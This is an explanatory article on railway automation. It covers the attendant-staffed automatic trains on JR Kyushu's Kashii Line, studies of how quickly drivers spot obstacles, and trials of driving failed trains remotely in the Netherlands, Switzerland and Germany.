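Automatic trains on the Kashii Line in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, carry someone in the front cab, unlike the ore train that ran into the stranded wagons in the Pilbara. This person has no driver's licence and cannot drive the train. The operator, JR Kyushu, was the first railway in the world to run a passenger service this way, at the level of automation called GoA2.5.

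The Kashii Line is an ordinary railway. According to the local news site Fukuoka Now, it has 16 stations and 46 level crossings in 25 kilometres, an average of one crossing about every 540 metres.

### Why ordinary railways are harder to automate

Metros keep people and cars off the track with tunnels, viaducts and platform doors. Most other railways have level crossings, open platform edges, and fences that people can get through or around. Their builders assumed a driver would be looking ahead, as Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) noted in its 2022 summary of how ordinary lines might run without drivers.

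Much of the danger on these lines comes from people outside the train. MLIT counted 19 accidents on Kyushu's private railways, excluding JR, in the year to March 2025. Nearly all involved people who crossed just ahead of a train, went onto the track, or touched a train from the platform, often while drunk. JR Kyushu has similar accidents. On 1 October 2026, one of its limited expresses hit a dump truck at a crossing on the Nippo Main Line, according to TBS NEWS DIG's *JR日豊本線 ２日始発から運転再開の予定 踏切でダンプカーと特急きりしま号が衝突で運転見合わせ* (2026).

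The ministry worked out what a railway would need to run trains at up to 120 km/h on such a line with nobody at the front. The list includes better fences, barriers against cars, trackside cameras, obstacle detectors at crossings, platform doors or gates, and forward-looking sensors on the train. A railway could do without some of this equipment if its trains ran at about 40 km/h, slowly enough to stop within the range of their sensors, but few passengers would welcome such slow trains.

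### A lookout instead of fences and sensors

The ministry's study group met eight times between December 2018 and March 2022. Railways were struggling to recruit and train drivers, especially in rural areas, where they were least able to pay for new equipment. GoA2.5 was the compromise because, in the ministry's comparison of the grades, a person at the front does the work that would otherwise require stronger fences, obstacle sensors and automatic emergency braking.

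If a train already had only a driver on board, replacing the driver with an attendant does not reduce the number of staff. It does let the railway hire from a wider range of people, who need less training.

MLIT requires an automated line to be at least as safe as it was before automation, much like the British "at least as good" test. But it also says that safety at crossings depends on the public obeying the law, and that railways should look for reasonable measures they can afford. These positions can conflict. A driver who brakes for a trespasser sometimes saves a life, even when the trespasser is at fault, so a railway that loses some of those rescues becomes less safe.

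### Building on the protection the line already had

A train that drives itself needs separate protection in case the driving computer makes a mistake. Japan's earlier automatic lines use automatic train control (ATC), which sends the train information continuously, for example through the rails. Most other lines use automatic train stop (ATS), which mainly sends information when the train crosses a beacon on the track. In *Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN* (2022), Hiraguri and Fujita of Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute report that ATS accounts for more than 90% of the country's train protection and that replacing it with ATC would take a huge investment.

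JR Kyushu already had a good version of ATS. Its trains carry a database of the line and track their own position by measuring wheel rotation and correcting it at beacons. The equipment calculates how fast the train may go on its way to a curve or a red signal, and brakes if the train exceeds that speed. Compared with ATC, this left two gaps:

- The equipment did not check the train's speed from a standstill, so a train could set off wrongly before it reached a beacon.
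- If a signal suddenly turned red, a train between beacons would not know until it reached the next one.

Engineers added a driving computer that checks the train's speed from zero, and extra beacons to stop trains passing red signals. The computer is designed to stop the train 80 metres short of a red signal. Because safety partly depends on this computer, its makers had to design it to fail safely, which is not required for the driving computer on an ATC line. Hiraguri and Fujita also count the person at the front as part of what keeps the train safe.

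### The attendant's job

The ministry's model for a rural line with beacon-based protection closely matches the Kashii Line. In that model, the attendant has several duties besides emergency stops and evacuations.

1. At a station, the attendant closes the doors, checks the signal and the platform, and tells the train to start.
2. The train accelerates, keeps to the speed limits and stops at the next station by itself.
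3. On the way, the attendant looks for obstacles and for special warning signals beside the track, and listens for strange noises.
4. If anything is wrong, the attendant makes an emergency stop.

When a detector finds a stalled car at a crossing, the attendant must still see the warning signal and stop the train, which is a weak point of this model. The Keikyu driver in Yokohama took about four seconds to brake for such a signal. For trains with nobody at the front, the ministry suggests connecting these warnings directly to the brakes, and doing so would help an attendant too.

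If the train has stopped on a bridge or in a tunnel, a controller can instruct the attendant to enter a command, and the automation then moves the train to a better place for passengers to get off. The automation can also reposition a train that has stopped slightly out of place at a platform. The Yokohama line stopped reversing trains automatically after its accident, but its trains had nobody at the front to notice movement in the wrong direction.

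The attendant never takes over the driving, so GoA2.5 avoids a handover to a driver who may be out of practice. But if the automation fails completely, the train has to wait for a licensed driver, and how long passengers wait depends on how far away the nearest one is.

### From licensed drivers to attendants

JR Kyushu kept licensed drivers in the cab for more than three years of automatic operation before replacing them. Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu expands automated train initiatives* describes separate tests of a driver-support system on the Kagoshima Main Line, between Akama and Kurume.

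| Date | Stage | Person at the front |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2019 | Tests in a factory, in a depot and between three Kashii Line stations | Test staff |
| End of 2020 | Automatic passenger trains between Saitozaki and Kashii, 12.9 km | Licensed driver |
| December 2022 | Planned start of GoA2.5 demonstration runs | Licensed driver acting as an attendant |
| March 2024 | GoA2.5 passenger service | Attendant without a licence |
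| December 2025 | Planned start of automatic running between Mojikō and Kokura, and Kokura and Usa | Licensed driver |
| Late 2027 | Planned GoA2.5 on parts of the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines | Attendant without a licence |

Before the first passenger service, the engineers tuned the system over 2,500 kilometres of running and 1,000 station stops. In the demonstration stage, the driver pressed a button to start the train and then kept a hand on the emergency stop. This tested whether the job was possible, but with a trained driver doing it, who would probably recognise trouble sooner than a new attendant.

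JR Kyushu expected trouble recruiting drivers, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line*. An attendant still has to learn the warning signals, the doors, the cab equipment and how to evacuate a train. The training is shorter mainly because the attendant doesn't have to learn to drive a particular route. In Britain, a new driver typically takes 13 to 18 months to learn a first route, according to Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*.

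In a citation published by MLIT, the prize committee praised JR Kyushu for avoiding large new investment along the track. *Analysis of Railway Innovation from the Perspective of Institutional Logic* (Ando, 2025) examines how the company came to be first. Other operators are also interested, and MLIT took a group of them to see the line in August 2024.

There seem to be no reports of the automatic driving injuring anyone since the service began. That is encouraging, but two and three-quarter years is too short a period to conclude much from. A line that averaged one crossing collision every five years with drivers would have a 58% chance of going that long without one.

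The extension will cost about ¥3 billion, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*. If the trains run faster or stop less often than on the Kashii Line, it will be a harder test for the attendant, who would have to see further ahead and keep watching for longer.

### When it is too late to stop

On 2 July 2023, a JR Kyushu driver on another rural line, the Karatsu Line, was travelling at about 76 km/h towards a crossing without barriers or warning lights. Someone ran towards the crossing when the train was about 35 metres away. The driver immediately sounded the horn and applied the emergency brake, but the train hit and killed the person and stopped about 260 metres beyond the crossing, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board, part of MLIT.

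The train needed about 295 metres to stop after the driver saw the person. At 76 km/h, it covered the 35 metres to the crossing in 1.7 seconds, when the brakes had probably hardly begun to work.

The distance *d* that a train needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the brakes take hold, and *b* is how hard they slow the train. If *t* was two seconds, the train travelled 42 metres before braking and 253 metres while braking, so *b* was about 0.88 m/s². On those figures, this is what would happen if someone stood still on the track ahead of the same train.

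| Distance at which the driver sees the person | Speed of the train when it reaches the person |
|---|---|
| 35 m | 76 km/h |
| 60 m | 73 km/h |
| 150 m | 58 km/h |
| 240 m | 35 km/h |
| 295 m | The train just stops |

The train travels 21 metres during each second of inattention. If the driver saw the person at 240 metres but took one second longer to brake, the train would reach the person at about 42 km/h instead of 35. If the driver first saw the person at 35 metres, the extra second would make no difference to the speed.

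A train at 40 km/h would need only about 92 metres to stop, which shows why the ministry considered that speed for trains that rely on their own sensors. Seeing someone too late to stop the train can still be useful if the horn makes them move.

### How far ahead drivers see

A lookout's ability to see someone 295 metres away depends heavily on the light. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the measurements made so far. In one set of German field tests, drivers typically saw a person at 240 metres by day, or at 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night they saw people at less than 60 metres, with or without the jacket. A train with the Karatsu train's brakes would have to be travelling at about 31 km/h or less to stop within 60 metres.

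Russian tests in very clear conditions gave longer distances, averaging 323 metres for an adult-sized target and 186 metres for a child-sized one. In Japanese accident statistics, drivers typically saw a fallen tree at 60 metres and a fallen rock at 30. Part of this gap is probably because drivers who see an obstacle early and stop in time don't have an accident, so accident records mostly contain late sightings.

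Tagiew and Balaji also cite a study of accidents in an unnamed European region from January 2022 to January 2024. It estimated that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and 12% across all conditions. Most of the time, then, even a trained driver sees the obstacle too late to avoid it. The estimate does not count the benefit of hitting something at a lower speed.

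### Testing drivers in a simulator

Tagiew and Balaji work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, a government body that is preparing for the approval of driverless trains on open lines. The centre paid for an experiment to measure how quickly drivers react to obstacles, so that regulators could compare cameras with human drivers.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin tested 18 qualified drivers in one simulator, and the German Aerospace Center tested 25 in another. The drivers drove along straight track at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Occasionally a cube appeared about 800 metres ahead, and they had to sound the horn when they saw it. The cubes measured 90 or 180 centimetres and were either the orange of German railway safety jackets or a dull brown. The researchers also varied the train protection, from driving purely by sight to the European Train Control System, which shows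 the driver speed limits in the cab.

The experiment produced 711 measurements, each with a reaction time, a distance to the cube and the time left before the train would reach it. Tagiew and Balaji released them as a public data set without reporting an average for each condition. They found that the reaction times don't reliably follow a standard bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, so they recommend statistical tests that don't require one.

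They also don't report how many cubes the drivers missed. If every driver had met every planned cube, there would have been 756 measurements, so 45 (6%) are absent. Some may be real misses and others technical faults. The difference matters a great deal when approving a camera, because a system that never reacts is much worse than one that reacts slowly.

The two simulators also showed the cubes at different sizes. In the Berlin simulator, a 90-centimetre cube 800 metres away looked about the right size for that distance, but in the other it looked as big as a real one would at about 460 metres. Pooling the results would make drivers seem better at spotting distant objects than they are.

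A more basic problem is that the drivers knew cubes were coming. They met one every few minutes on average, whereas a real driver may go weeks without seeing an obstacle. The results therefore come from people who were alert and watching for obstacles.

### Turning a driver's reaction into a pass mark

European rules let an applicant show that a new railway system's risks are acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as the similar system. Specialists generally accept that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to a human eye for this comparison. If a train uses a sensor that is not similar enough to the eye, the applicant must find another comparison or use one of the other two methods, and still show at least the same level of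 safety.

A regulator could then set a separate pass mark for each condition. Suppose drivers approaching a small brown cube at 100 km/h react within 8 seconds half the time and within 15 seconds nine times out of ten (these times are invented). The train is 578 metres from the cube after 8 seconds and 383 metres away after 15. With the Karatsu train's brakes, it needs about 490 metres to stop, so it would stop in time after the 8-second reaction but not after the 15-second one. A camera that matched the typical driver could still cause more collisions if its slow reactions were slower or more frequent than a driver's, so the pass mark needs to cover slow reactions and complete misses as well as the typical reaction time.

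It also needs a limit on false alarms, because a camera that braked for every shadow would react quickly but often stop the train unnecessarily.

The difficulty of the test depends on where the human figures come from. A camera that matches an alert driver in a simulator probably does better than a real driver at the end of a dull shift. Accident records would reflect real driving more closely and set a lower pass mark, but railways rarely publish them. For a first approval, the simulator's stricter standard seems safer, provided the regulator adds night, rain and curves, which make real lookouts perform worse.

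Cameras still have trouble detecting distant signals. In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, H, McD and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a public set of railway images and ran a quick check on pictures of green signals 400 metres away. It found none of them. British drivers need to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. The training images were mainly for recognising obstacles and track, so better images might well fix the problem. Trains on the Kashii Line receive signal information from beacons rather than cameras.

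### Do people keep watching when the train drives itself?

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well the Kashii attendants pay attention. The nearest evidence comes from drivers on GoA2 trains.

*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation for Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership. Seven Dutch drivers took part, along with 13 traffic controllers, who set routes, and six network controllers, who replan the service. Each team ran two scenarios with ordinary driving, then repeated them with self-driving trains. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

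| Average workload | Delays, ordinary driving | Delays, automatic driving | Disruption, ordinary driving | Disruption, automatic driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload hardly changed. The controllers' workload rose, but the rise was statistically significant only in the delay scenario. Automatic trains follow the timetable to the second, so controllers had to keep correcting a plan they had previously left alone. The real increase could be larger than the ratings indicate, because the participants had already seen the same scenarios and said this made the automatic runs easier. It could also be smaller, because they were using unfamiliar software with some faults.

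These ratings are a poor measure of attention, because a bored driver and a comfortable one might both choose a three. Only three drivers rated the automatic run with delays, all seven were test drivers with earlier experience of such trains, and the simulator could not stage an emergency. In discussions afterwards, drivers named boredom, reduced attention and fading skills as risks. A few wanted the display to show when the automation was about to brake. An attendant approaching a red signal might want the same information, to avoid pressing the emergency button too early or too late.

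Real accidents support the drivers' worries. Dressler and colleagues cite incidents at Notting Hill Gate in London in 2018 and on the Bucharest metro in 2019 as examples of monotony contributing to errors on GoA2 trains. An earlier Dutch simulation study raised the possibility of limiting automatic driving to set periods, so that drivers would regularly take the controls. JR Kyushu can't do this with its attendants, who don't drive, so it can only give them breaks or other work.

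### What drivers know besides how to look

Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight people from Britain's railways, most of whom had experience as drivers. Two of them said that a car driver reacts to signals as they appear, while a train driver must know kilometres in advance where the signals, crossings and station approaches are. On the Kashii Line, the on-board database now holds much of this knowledge, but it will not help an attendant notice that a familiar embankment looks different after heavy rain.

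Drivers also work closely with signallers, who know what is happening beyond the driver's view, and with guards, who deal with trouble on board. A driver may override either with good enough reason. A Kashii attendant has less authority, since a controller must decide when a stopped train moves again. This limit is sensible for someone with less training, but it gives the controller more to do during an incident.

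The interviewees wanted technology that helps drivers, such as information projected onto the windscreen, and did not think the railway was ready to remove them. ASLEF, the train drivers' union, helped recruit the interviewees, so they were unlikely to favour removing drivers. But one of their examples is evidence against relying on any lookout. At Stonehaven in Scotland in 2020, a train derailed after running into debris from a slope. Hunter and colleagues thought it impractical to expect anyone to spot the debris early from the cab, and proper drainage would have done more to prevent the derailment.

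### Can someone do this job well?

The obvious objection to GoA2.5 is that a person who only watches will watch badly. Decades of laboratory work on vigilance support this, as do accidents on GoA2 trains. Attendants may find it harder than drivers to stay alert, because they can't take the controls to keep themselves engaged.

But the Kashii attendant watches for shorter stretches than people in a two-hour laboratory test, because the line has 16 stations in 25 kilometres and the train stops on average every 1.7 kilometres. If JR Kyushu follows the ministry's model, the attendant closes the doors, checks the platform and presses a button at each stop. These interruptions probably help the attendant stay alert, though nobody has shown by how much. The job also doesn't depend on a rarely used manual skill that fades between emergencies, since pressing a stop button is easy to practise.

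The European estimates suggest that drivers would avoid about 12 of every 100 imminent collisions across all conditions, leaving 88. If attendants avoided a third fewer, there would be 92 collisions, an increase of about 5%. In good visibility, the increase would be about 13%. The Kashii Line could differ a lot from the unnamed region in those estimates, but these figures show why better equipment at crossings might save more people than a more attentive attendant. They also show that a line with a bored attendant could fail the ministry's test of equal safety unless the railway made up the difference elsewhere.

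The reply that staff are available is a strong one in rural Kyushu, where the alternative may be fewer trains. GoA2 would not solve the staffing problem because it still needs drivers, and some of the Dutch drivers said they might leave the profession if they had to use automatic driving all the time. Passengers may also prefer to have someone aboard. Dressler and colleagues report a European survey of 519 people in which support was strong for GoA2 and GoA3 but much lower for trains with no staff.

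GoA2.5 therefore looks reasonable for a slow line with frequent stops. The case is weaker for a fast train with long gaps between stations, where the attendant has more time to lose concentration and needs to see much further ahead. Before the main-line extension opens, JR Kyushu could test attendants and drivers in the same simulator near the end of a shift, with one obstacle in several hours instead of one every few minutes.

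## Driving a failed train from elsewhere: trials in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland

If the automation on a Kashii Line train fails completely, the passengers have to wait for a licensed driver to reach them. With remote driving, that driver could operate the train over a data link instead of travelling to it. Railways and researchers in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands have tried this in recent years, with a qualified driver on the train in case something went wrong.

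A remote train operator could rescue a GoA4 train whose automation has stopped working, or move empty trains between stations and yards, which would save drivers a lot of travelling. Most of the evidence comes from moving empty trains. The driving is similar, but a rescue starts without warning and may involve passengers.

### From a stopped train to the next station

When the automation can no longer drive safely, the train stops and an alarm alerts a remote train operator. Dressler, Quante and Mühl (2026), in *Remote train operation (RTO)*, propose a job in which the operator takes over only after the train has stopped. The operator therefore does not have to take control of a moving train within seconds, which Bainbridge thought people could not do reliably.

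The operator has to find out what has failed, where the train is and which way it is facing. They have camera pictures and data such as speed, brake pressure, door status and fault messages. Some faults will rule out remote driving, and technicians will have to travel to the train. Naumann and Dreßler, in *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, warn that this could cause long delays when no staff are on board. They suggest starting GoA4 on main lines with short trips, such as those from a yard to the first station.

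Before moving the train, the operator asks for control from the signaller, who sets the route and knows what else is on the line. The train also makes its own checks. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch train that accepted a remote driver only if the desk had the right authorisation, nobody on board had control and the connection was working properly.

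In *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving*, Funke, Haber and colleagues (2026) expect a fallback for empty passenger trains to at least let the operator drive to the nearest station or depot, where local staff can take over. The operator would probably drive slowly. At 40 km/h, the limit in the German tests on a public line, a train covers 10 km in 15 minutes.

Finally, control passes back to the automation, if it has recovered, or to a person at the station. Rappo, Wyss and Napoli (2026), in *Results of remotely controlled shunting*, recommend showing signallers on their screens when someone is driving a vehicle remotely. This looks well worth doing, because controllers in Kuala Lumpur and the Pilbara seem to have been wrong about how a train was running.

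### Late pictures and lost links

A remote operator always sees the track as it was a moment ago. In the Dutch trial, video usually took 150 to 200 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen. At 125 km/h, a train covers about 7 metres in 200 milliseconds. Sending a brake command back to the train adds further delay.

Drivers seem to cope well with delays of this size. *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material* (Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers, 2026) reports that NS, the Dutch railway, had found in simulators that delays of up to 600 milliseconds had no serious effect on driving. Swiss drivers managed with a delay of about 500 milliseconds at up to 30 km/h. A driver can allow for a constant delay, but a sudden increase may surprise them just as they need to brake.

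In the Netherlands, the delay occasionally jumped to 1.2 seconds when the public mobile network was busy. The train did not react until a delay had lasted two seconds, so at full speed a driver could have been looking at a picture taken 42 metres back without the train braking automatically.

The Dutch and Swiss engineers chose different responses to a lost link:

| | Dutch trial | Swiss trial |
|---|---|---|
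| Top speed | 125 km/h | 30 km/h |
| First reaction | Full service brake after 2 seconds | Motor power off after 1 second |
| If the link stays down | Train stops and applies its parking brake | Service brake comes on if the link is not back within 3 seconds |
| If the link returns | Driver must set the lever to zero before driving again | Power returns at once if the link is back within 3 seconds |

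A good reason to drive a failed train slowly is that it travels less far before the brakes come on. During that two-second delay, a train covers 22 metres at 40 km/h, compared with 69 metres at 125 km/h.

A frozen picture can be more dangerous than a blank screen, because it may show a clear track that is no longer clear. People in the first German test said they needed to know when the picture had frozen. The designers then added a running clock to each video, and the clock turned red if the video was delayed.

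Stopping the train keeps it safe, but it leaves the operator with a stranded train and no link to it. During one weekend of the Dutch trial, a festival with 17,500 visitors near Enschede station overloaded the mobile network and made remote driving impossible. Such crowds also fill trains, so remote driving could fail on the days when passengers need it most. Braakman and colleagues suggest reserving part of the mobile network for trains. That would help with crowds but not in places with no coverage, where a stranded train may also be far from help.

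### Driving by tablet

The German project ARTE (Automated Regional Trains in Lower Saxony) tried a tablet computer as a much simpler control desk. The train maker Alstom, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Berlin ran the project. They expected a person to drive for only 10 to 20 minutes at a time, after the automation failed.

A remote train operator could use the tablet in a control room, or an attendant with extra training could use it on board.

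*Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control* (Naumann and Adam, 2025) reports three tests with a total of 36 people. In the first, 13 people drove a model train from a separate room, guided by video from a camera on the locomotive. In the second, another 13 drove a real train on Alstom's closed track in Salzgitter, holding it at 10 and then 25 km/h before stopping at a flag. In the third, eight drivers and two attendants each drove 7 km in both directions on a public line, between ordinary signals.

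The participants in the two real-train tests rated their mental workload on a scale where 100 is ideal, higher scores mean too much work, and lower scores mean too little.

| Where the person drove from | Average workload |
|---|---|
| Closed track, driver's cab | 105 |
| Closed track, passenger area | 103 |
| Closed track, standing beside the train (a shorter task) | 104 |
| Closed track, control room about 1 km away | 110 |
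| Public line, driver's cab | 84 |
| Public line, passenger area | 83 |

The control room scored worst, but only by five to seven points, which is small compared with the differences between individuals. Driving from there should have been easier, because everyone did it last, after practising in the other positions, and had a larger screen. However, the video was slow and kept breaking up, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from that of a bad connection.

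ARTE's evidence is stronger for an attendant with a tablet than for a remote operator, because nobody drove from a control room on the public line. Even on board, people found it harder to follow what was happening from the passenger area than from the cab, where they could see out of the front window. Some had trouble reading signals on the video, and some found it tiring to keep watching the tablet.

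The bigger drawback of this plan is that an attendant watching a tablet can't help a passenger who has fainted. On a stranded train with a good link, it would probably be better for the remote operator to drive while the attendant stays with the passengers. The tablet would then be useful where mobile coverage is poor, if it could connect to the train by Wi-Fi.

### A regional train at up to 125 km/h

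NS ran a more demanding test between June and September 2025. Drivers at a desk in Utrecht drove a regional train 116 km away, between Hengelo and Enschede, among ordinary traffic. They made 92 runs, covering about 750 km in just over 18 hours. All were qualified drivers with no experience of remote driving. Each did three training runs, then four to seven recorded runs on the same day.

All of them quickly learned to accelerate, brake and follow signals from the desk. They drove more cautiously than usual, which made some trips slightly longer.

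They also had to stop at a mark on the platform of an intermediate station. The average error was 0.3 metres, but Braakman and colleagues counted stops short of the mark as positive and stops beyond it as negative, so errors in opposite directions offset each other. Some trains stopped more than 20 metres away. If direction is ignored, two misses of that size would put the average error across 92 runs above 0.4 metres, even if every other stop had been perfect. A passenger train that stopped 20 metres from the mark might leave some of its doors beyond the platform.

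The drivers thought a wide view and a zoomed view of the track were both essential. They hardly used the map, because they drove the same train all day and knew where it was. An operator who had just received an alarm from an unfamiliar place would probably need the map.

### A red signal that looked yellow

One run nearly ended badly. The test leader had just complimented the driver on how well they were getting used to the desk, and a lunch break was near. The signaller let the train leave ten minutes early, and the researchers used the extra time for an unplanned stop. Soon afterwards, the train came to a yellow signal, which was very unusual on that route.

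The driver braked a little, as the train protection required, but later said they had not consciously noticed the yellow signal. They hesitated over whether the next signal was yellow or red, decided it was yellow and announced this to the crew. By the time they realised it was red, the safety driver on board was already braking. The train stopped at a safe distance from the signal.

The driver thought they had been overconfident. The researchers also blamed tiredness, expectations from earlier runs, unfamiliar equipment and the difficulty of telling red from yellow on the screen. The cameras probably contributed a good deal. NS's supplier had chosen them for their quick response, but they reproduced colours poorly and sometimes made steady signal lamps seem to flicker. In a small side test, the safety driver and the remote driver called out each signal as soon as they were sure of it, and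 the safety driver did so earlier.

The trial's summary lists one safety intervention, but the results describe a second, when a driver did not recognise a flashing yellow signal. Two interventions in 750 km is one every 375 km, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 100 km to one every 3,000 km. Even one every 3,000 km would be worrying for everyday driving, although train protection might catch some of these mistakes. A higher rate could be acceptable for a fallback that railways use rarely and at low speed.

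Better cameras should help, and so should showing the operator what the signal means instead of a picture of a lamp. The European Train Control System already does this in the cab, and Funke and colleagues want remote desks to use its display as standard. But no Dutch shunting yard has the system, and neither does the line that ARTE used.

### Judging speed and distance

NS gave its new remote drivers a written briefing, half an hour of instruction and three practice runs of about ten minutes each. Most struggled to judge how far the train was from a buffer or a mark on the platform, and they also found it hard to know when to start braking from high speed. They improved when the crew on the train told them where they had stopped, but an operator rescuing an empty train would have no crew to ask.

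Part of the braking problem came from the desk, where the lowest brake setting braked the train harder than the same setting in the cab. Engineers can fix that, but it is harder to replace the sound and feel of a moving train, which drivers normally use to judge speed without looking at the dial. Several drivers broke the speed limit without noticing, reaching 132 km/h instead of 125. In NS's earlier simulator studies, drivers without sound or motion performed about as well as usual but had to work harder.

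In February and March 2024, 24 drivers from the Swiss railway SBB drove a locomotive remotely around a yard in Zurich. The drivers could not feel small changes in speed. As a partial solution, Rappo and colleagues recommend a digital display in the centre of the driver's view that shows speed to a tenth of a kilometre per hour. They found it especially useful below 40 km/h, for approaching obstacles and for noticing that a vehicle had started to roll.

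Suppose a train starts to roll down a gentle slope, accelerating at 0.05 m/s². It reaches speed *v* after *v* ÷ 0.05 seconds, by which time it has rolled *v*² ÷ (2 × 0.05) metres.

| Smallest change the display can show | Time until it changes | Distance rolled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km/h | 5.6 seconds | 77 cm |
| 0.1 km/h | 0.6 seconds | Less than 1 cm |

The data link would add a delay to both times, but the finer display would still warn the operator about five seconds sooner, which matters a lot if another train is standing a metre away.

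Practice may also help. Braakman and colleagues cite a study of remotely driven cars in Las Vegas, where safety drivers had to intervene much less often as the remote drivers gained experience. The improvement levelled off after 400 to 500 km. Each Dutch driver covered only about 60 to 80 km, so the trial mainly shows what beginners can do. The car figures may not apply to trains, but if they did, an operator who drove 10 km per rescue would need about 40 rescues to get that much experience. Railways would have to provide most of that practice in simulators or by having operators move empty trains.

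### Knowing where the train is

Someone who takes over a stopped train may not know which signal applies to it. The Swiss researchers tested this by giving drivers a locomotive in front of a set of points, with the relevant signal behind it and another signal visible ahead. The right response was to realise that the visible signal might belong to another track and ask the signaller. Only about two thirds of the attempts succeeded.

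The desk had a map based on satellite positioning, but it could show the locomotive's direction only once it was moving. An operator could set off the wrong way before noticing the mistake, much as the hostler did in Kuala Lumpur. Rappo and colleagues recommend a live track diagram that shows where the vehicle is and which way its camera is facing. They also point out that operators must tell the signaller the train's location, and that someone sitting in an office could easily give their own instead.

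Using the pictures, drivers usually stopped in time for large objects such as a buffer or another vehicle. But they noticed a drag shoe, a metal wedge that staff put on a rail to stop vehicles rolling, in only a quarter of attempts by day and 17% at night. The night session always came second, so they did worse despite having had more practice.

### Motion sickness, workload and fatigue

Watching a moving picture while sitting still can cause motion sickness. In the Dutch trial, two of seven drivers reported no discomfort and three had mild symptoms that might have had another cause. The other two had minor complaints across eight to ten symptoms, which suggests mild motion sickness. One of the researchers also felt unwell. Nobody had considered motion sickness when designing the desk, so a better design might reduce it.

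Three drivers said it took more effort than usual to process information, mainly because signals were hard to read. The effort did not ease during the day, so unfamiliarity with the desk was probably not the only cause. Four drivers found the controls more physically demanding, partly because they had to keep pressing an awkwardly placed button to prove they were alert.

The trainers saw clear signs of fatigue after sessions of about four hours, even though these included breaks and a normal shift lasts eight to ten hours. The Swiss drivers were only slightly sleepier after their sessions, perhaps because they drove more slowly and within a yard. If the Dutch result holds for experienced operators, railways will need to plan shorter shifts or fewer consecutive drives.

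Neither trial shows whether a remote driver stays alert over a long journey. The Dutch runs took about 12 minutes on average. Drivers often forgot to press the alertness button, which caused unwanted emergency braking, so the researchers gave the task to the safety driver after the first day.

### An on-call job

Operators who only waited for trains to fail would soon be bored, so Naumann and Dreßler favour an on-call job in which they do other railway work until an alarm sounds.

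Dressler, Quante and Mühl asked ten drivers and signallers to choose between options for 25 features of the job. The group agreed on these, among others:

- An operator drives one train at a time and may do other work while waiting.
- A system assigns trains to operators, several of whom share responsibility for an area.
- Operators work in local control rooms near stations.
- They drive only on routes they know and only types of train they have trained for.
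- Passenger trains still have staff on board.

Ten people are too few to settle how a new job should be designed, but most of their choices make sense. Drivers in the Dutch trial relied heavily on familiar trackside buildings and objects to work out where they were, so knowing the route seems particularly useful for remote driving. But requiring route knowledge leaves fewer operators who can take over a given train. If a railway has four on duty but only one knows both the route and the train, the other three can't help.

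In a survey of 100 drivers and signallers, about two thirds said they were moderately or highly likely to train for the job. Some of the Swiss drivers wanted to alternate between days at the desk and days on a locomotive. That would also keep their driving skills fresh, so it may be better than a full-time desk job.

### Emergency calls must reach someone

In the Dutch trial, the railway's safety radio still rang in the cab and not at the remote desk, which was one of the main reasons the train needed a driver on board. Funke and colleagues point out that paying for both a remote driver and one on board makes no commercial sense.

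They insist that a responsible operator must always answer when a signaller calls a train. This is harder than forwarding a telephone call, because signallers can also send an alert to every train in a particular place, for example to warn of danger on the line. The remote operator may be 100 km away, so the system has to pick the right desk using the train's position, not the operator's. It must also connect the call without much delay or loss of sound quality.

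The same rule would apply if one operator drove several trains at once, which Funke and colleagues think is unlikely. The operator would have to answer a call about one train without neglecting another that was moving.

### What the trials left out

The Dutch researchers excluded equipment failures and emergencies, the situations in which a GoA4 train would need rescuing. Staff on the train prepared it, tested its brakes and operated its doors. When a coupling jammed during a related test, the safety driver had to fix it on site. No severe weather occurred during the trials. The researchers noted that dirt on the camera lenses could become a problem with nobody there to clean them.

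None of the Dutch runs carried passengers. The French remote control desk is meant for a harder case, a stopped train that may have people on board. The operator would also need to talk to the passengers, reassure them and control the doors. Unless somebody else handled these tasks, they would distract the operator from driving.

Freight trains would be harder to drive remotely. Their air brakes act with a noticeable delay along the train, and a driver who changes power too abruptly can break a coupling, as happened to the automated train in the Pilbara. The Swiss locomotive pulled no wagons, so the trial provides little evidence about these difficulties. Funke and colleagues expect freight railways to need remote driving ready at the same time as GoA4.

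The trials also did not test how operators respond when caught by surprise. Every participant had come in to drive a train that day and had received instructions first. An on-call operator might be halfway through a report when the alarm sounds, weeks after their last rescue. The train would be standing still, so they could take a few minutes to work out what has happened. But the French metro regulator warns that passengers stuck in a tunnel may start to open the doors after 10 to 15 minutes.

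It is also unclear how many trains one operator could cover. Funke and colleagues say that one person could supervise several freight trains while the automation is working, but that each failed train needs its own remote driver. As an invented example, suppose one operator covers 40 trains, each train needs rescuing once every 1,000 hours, and a rescue takes half an hour. The operator would get a call about once every 25 hours and be busy 2% of the time. If failures were independent, only about one failed train in 50 would have to wait for the operator to finish with another.

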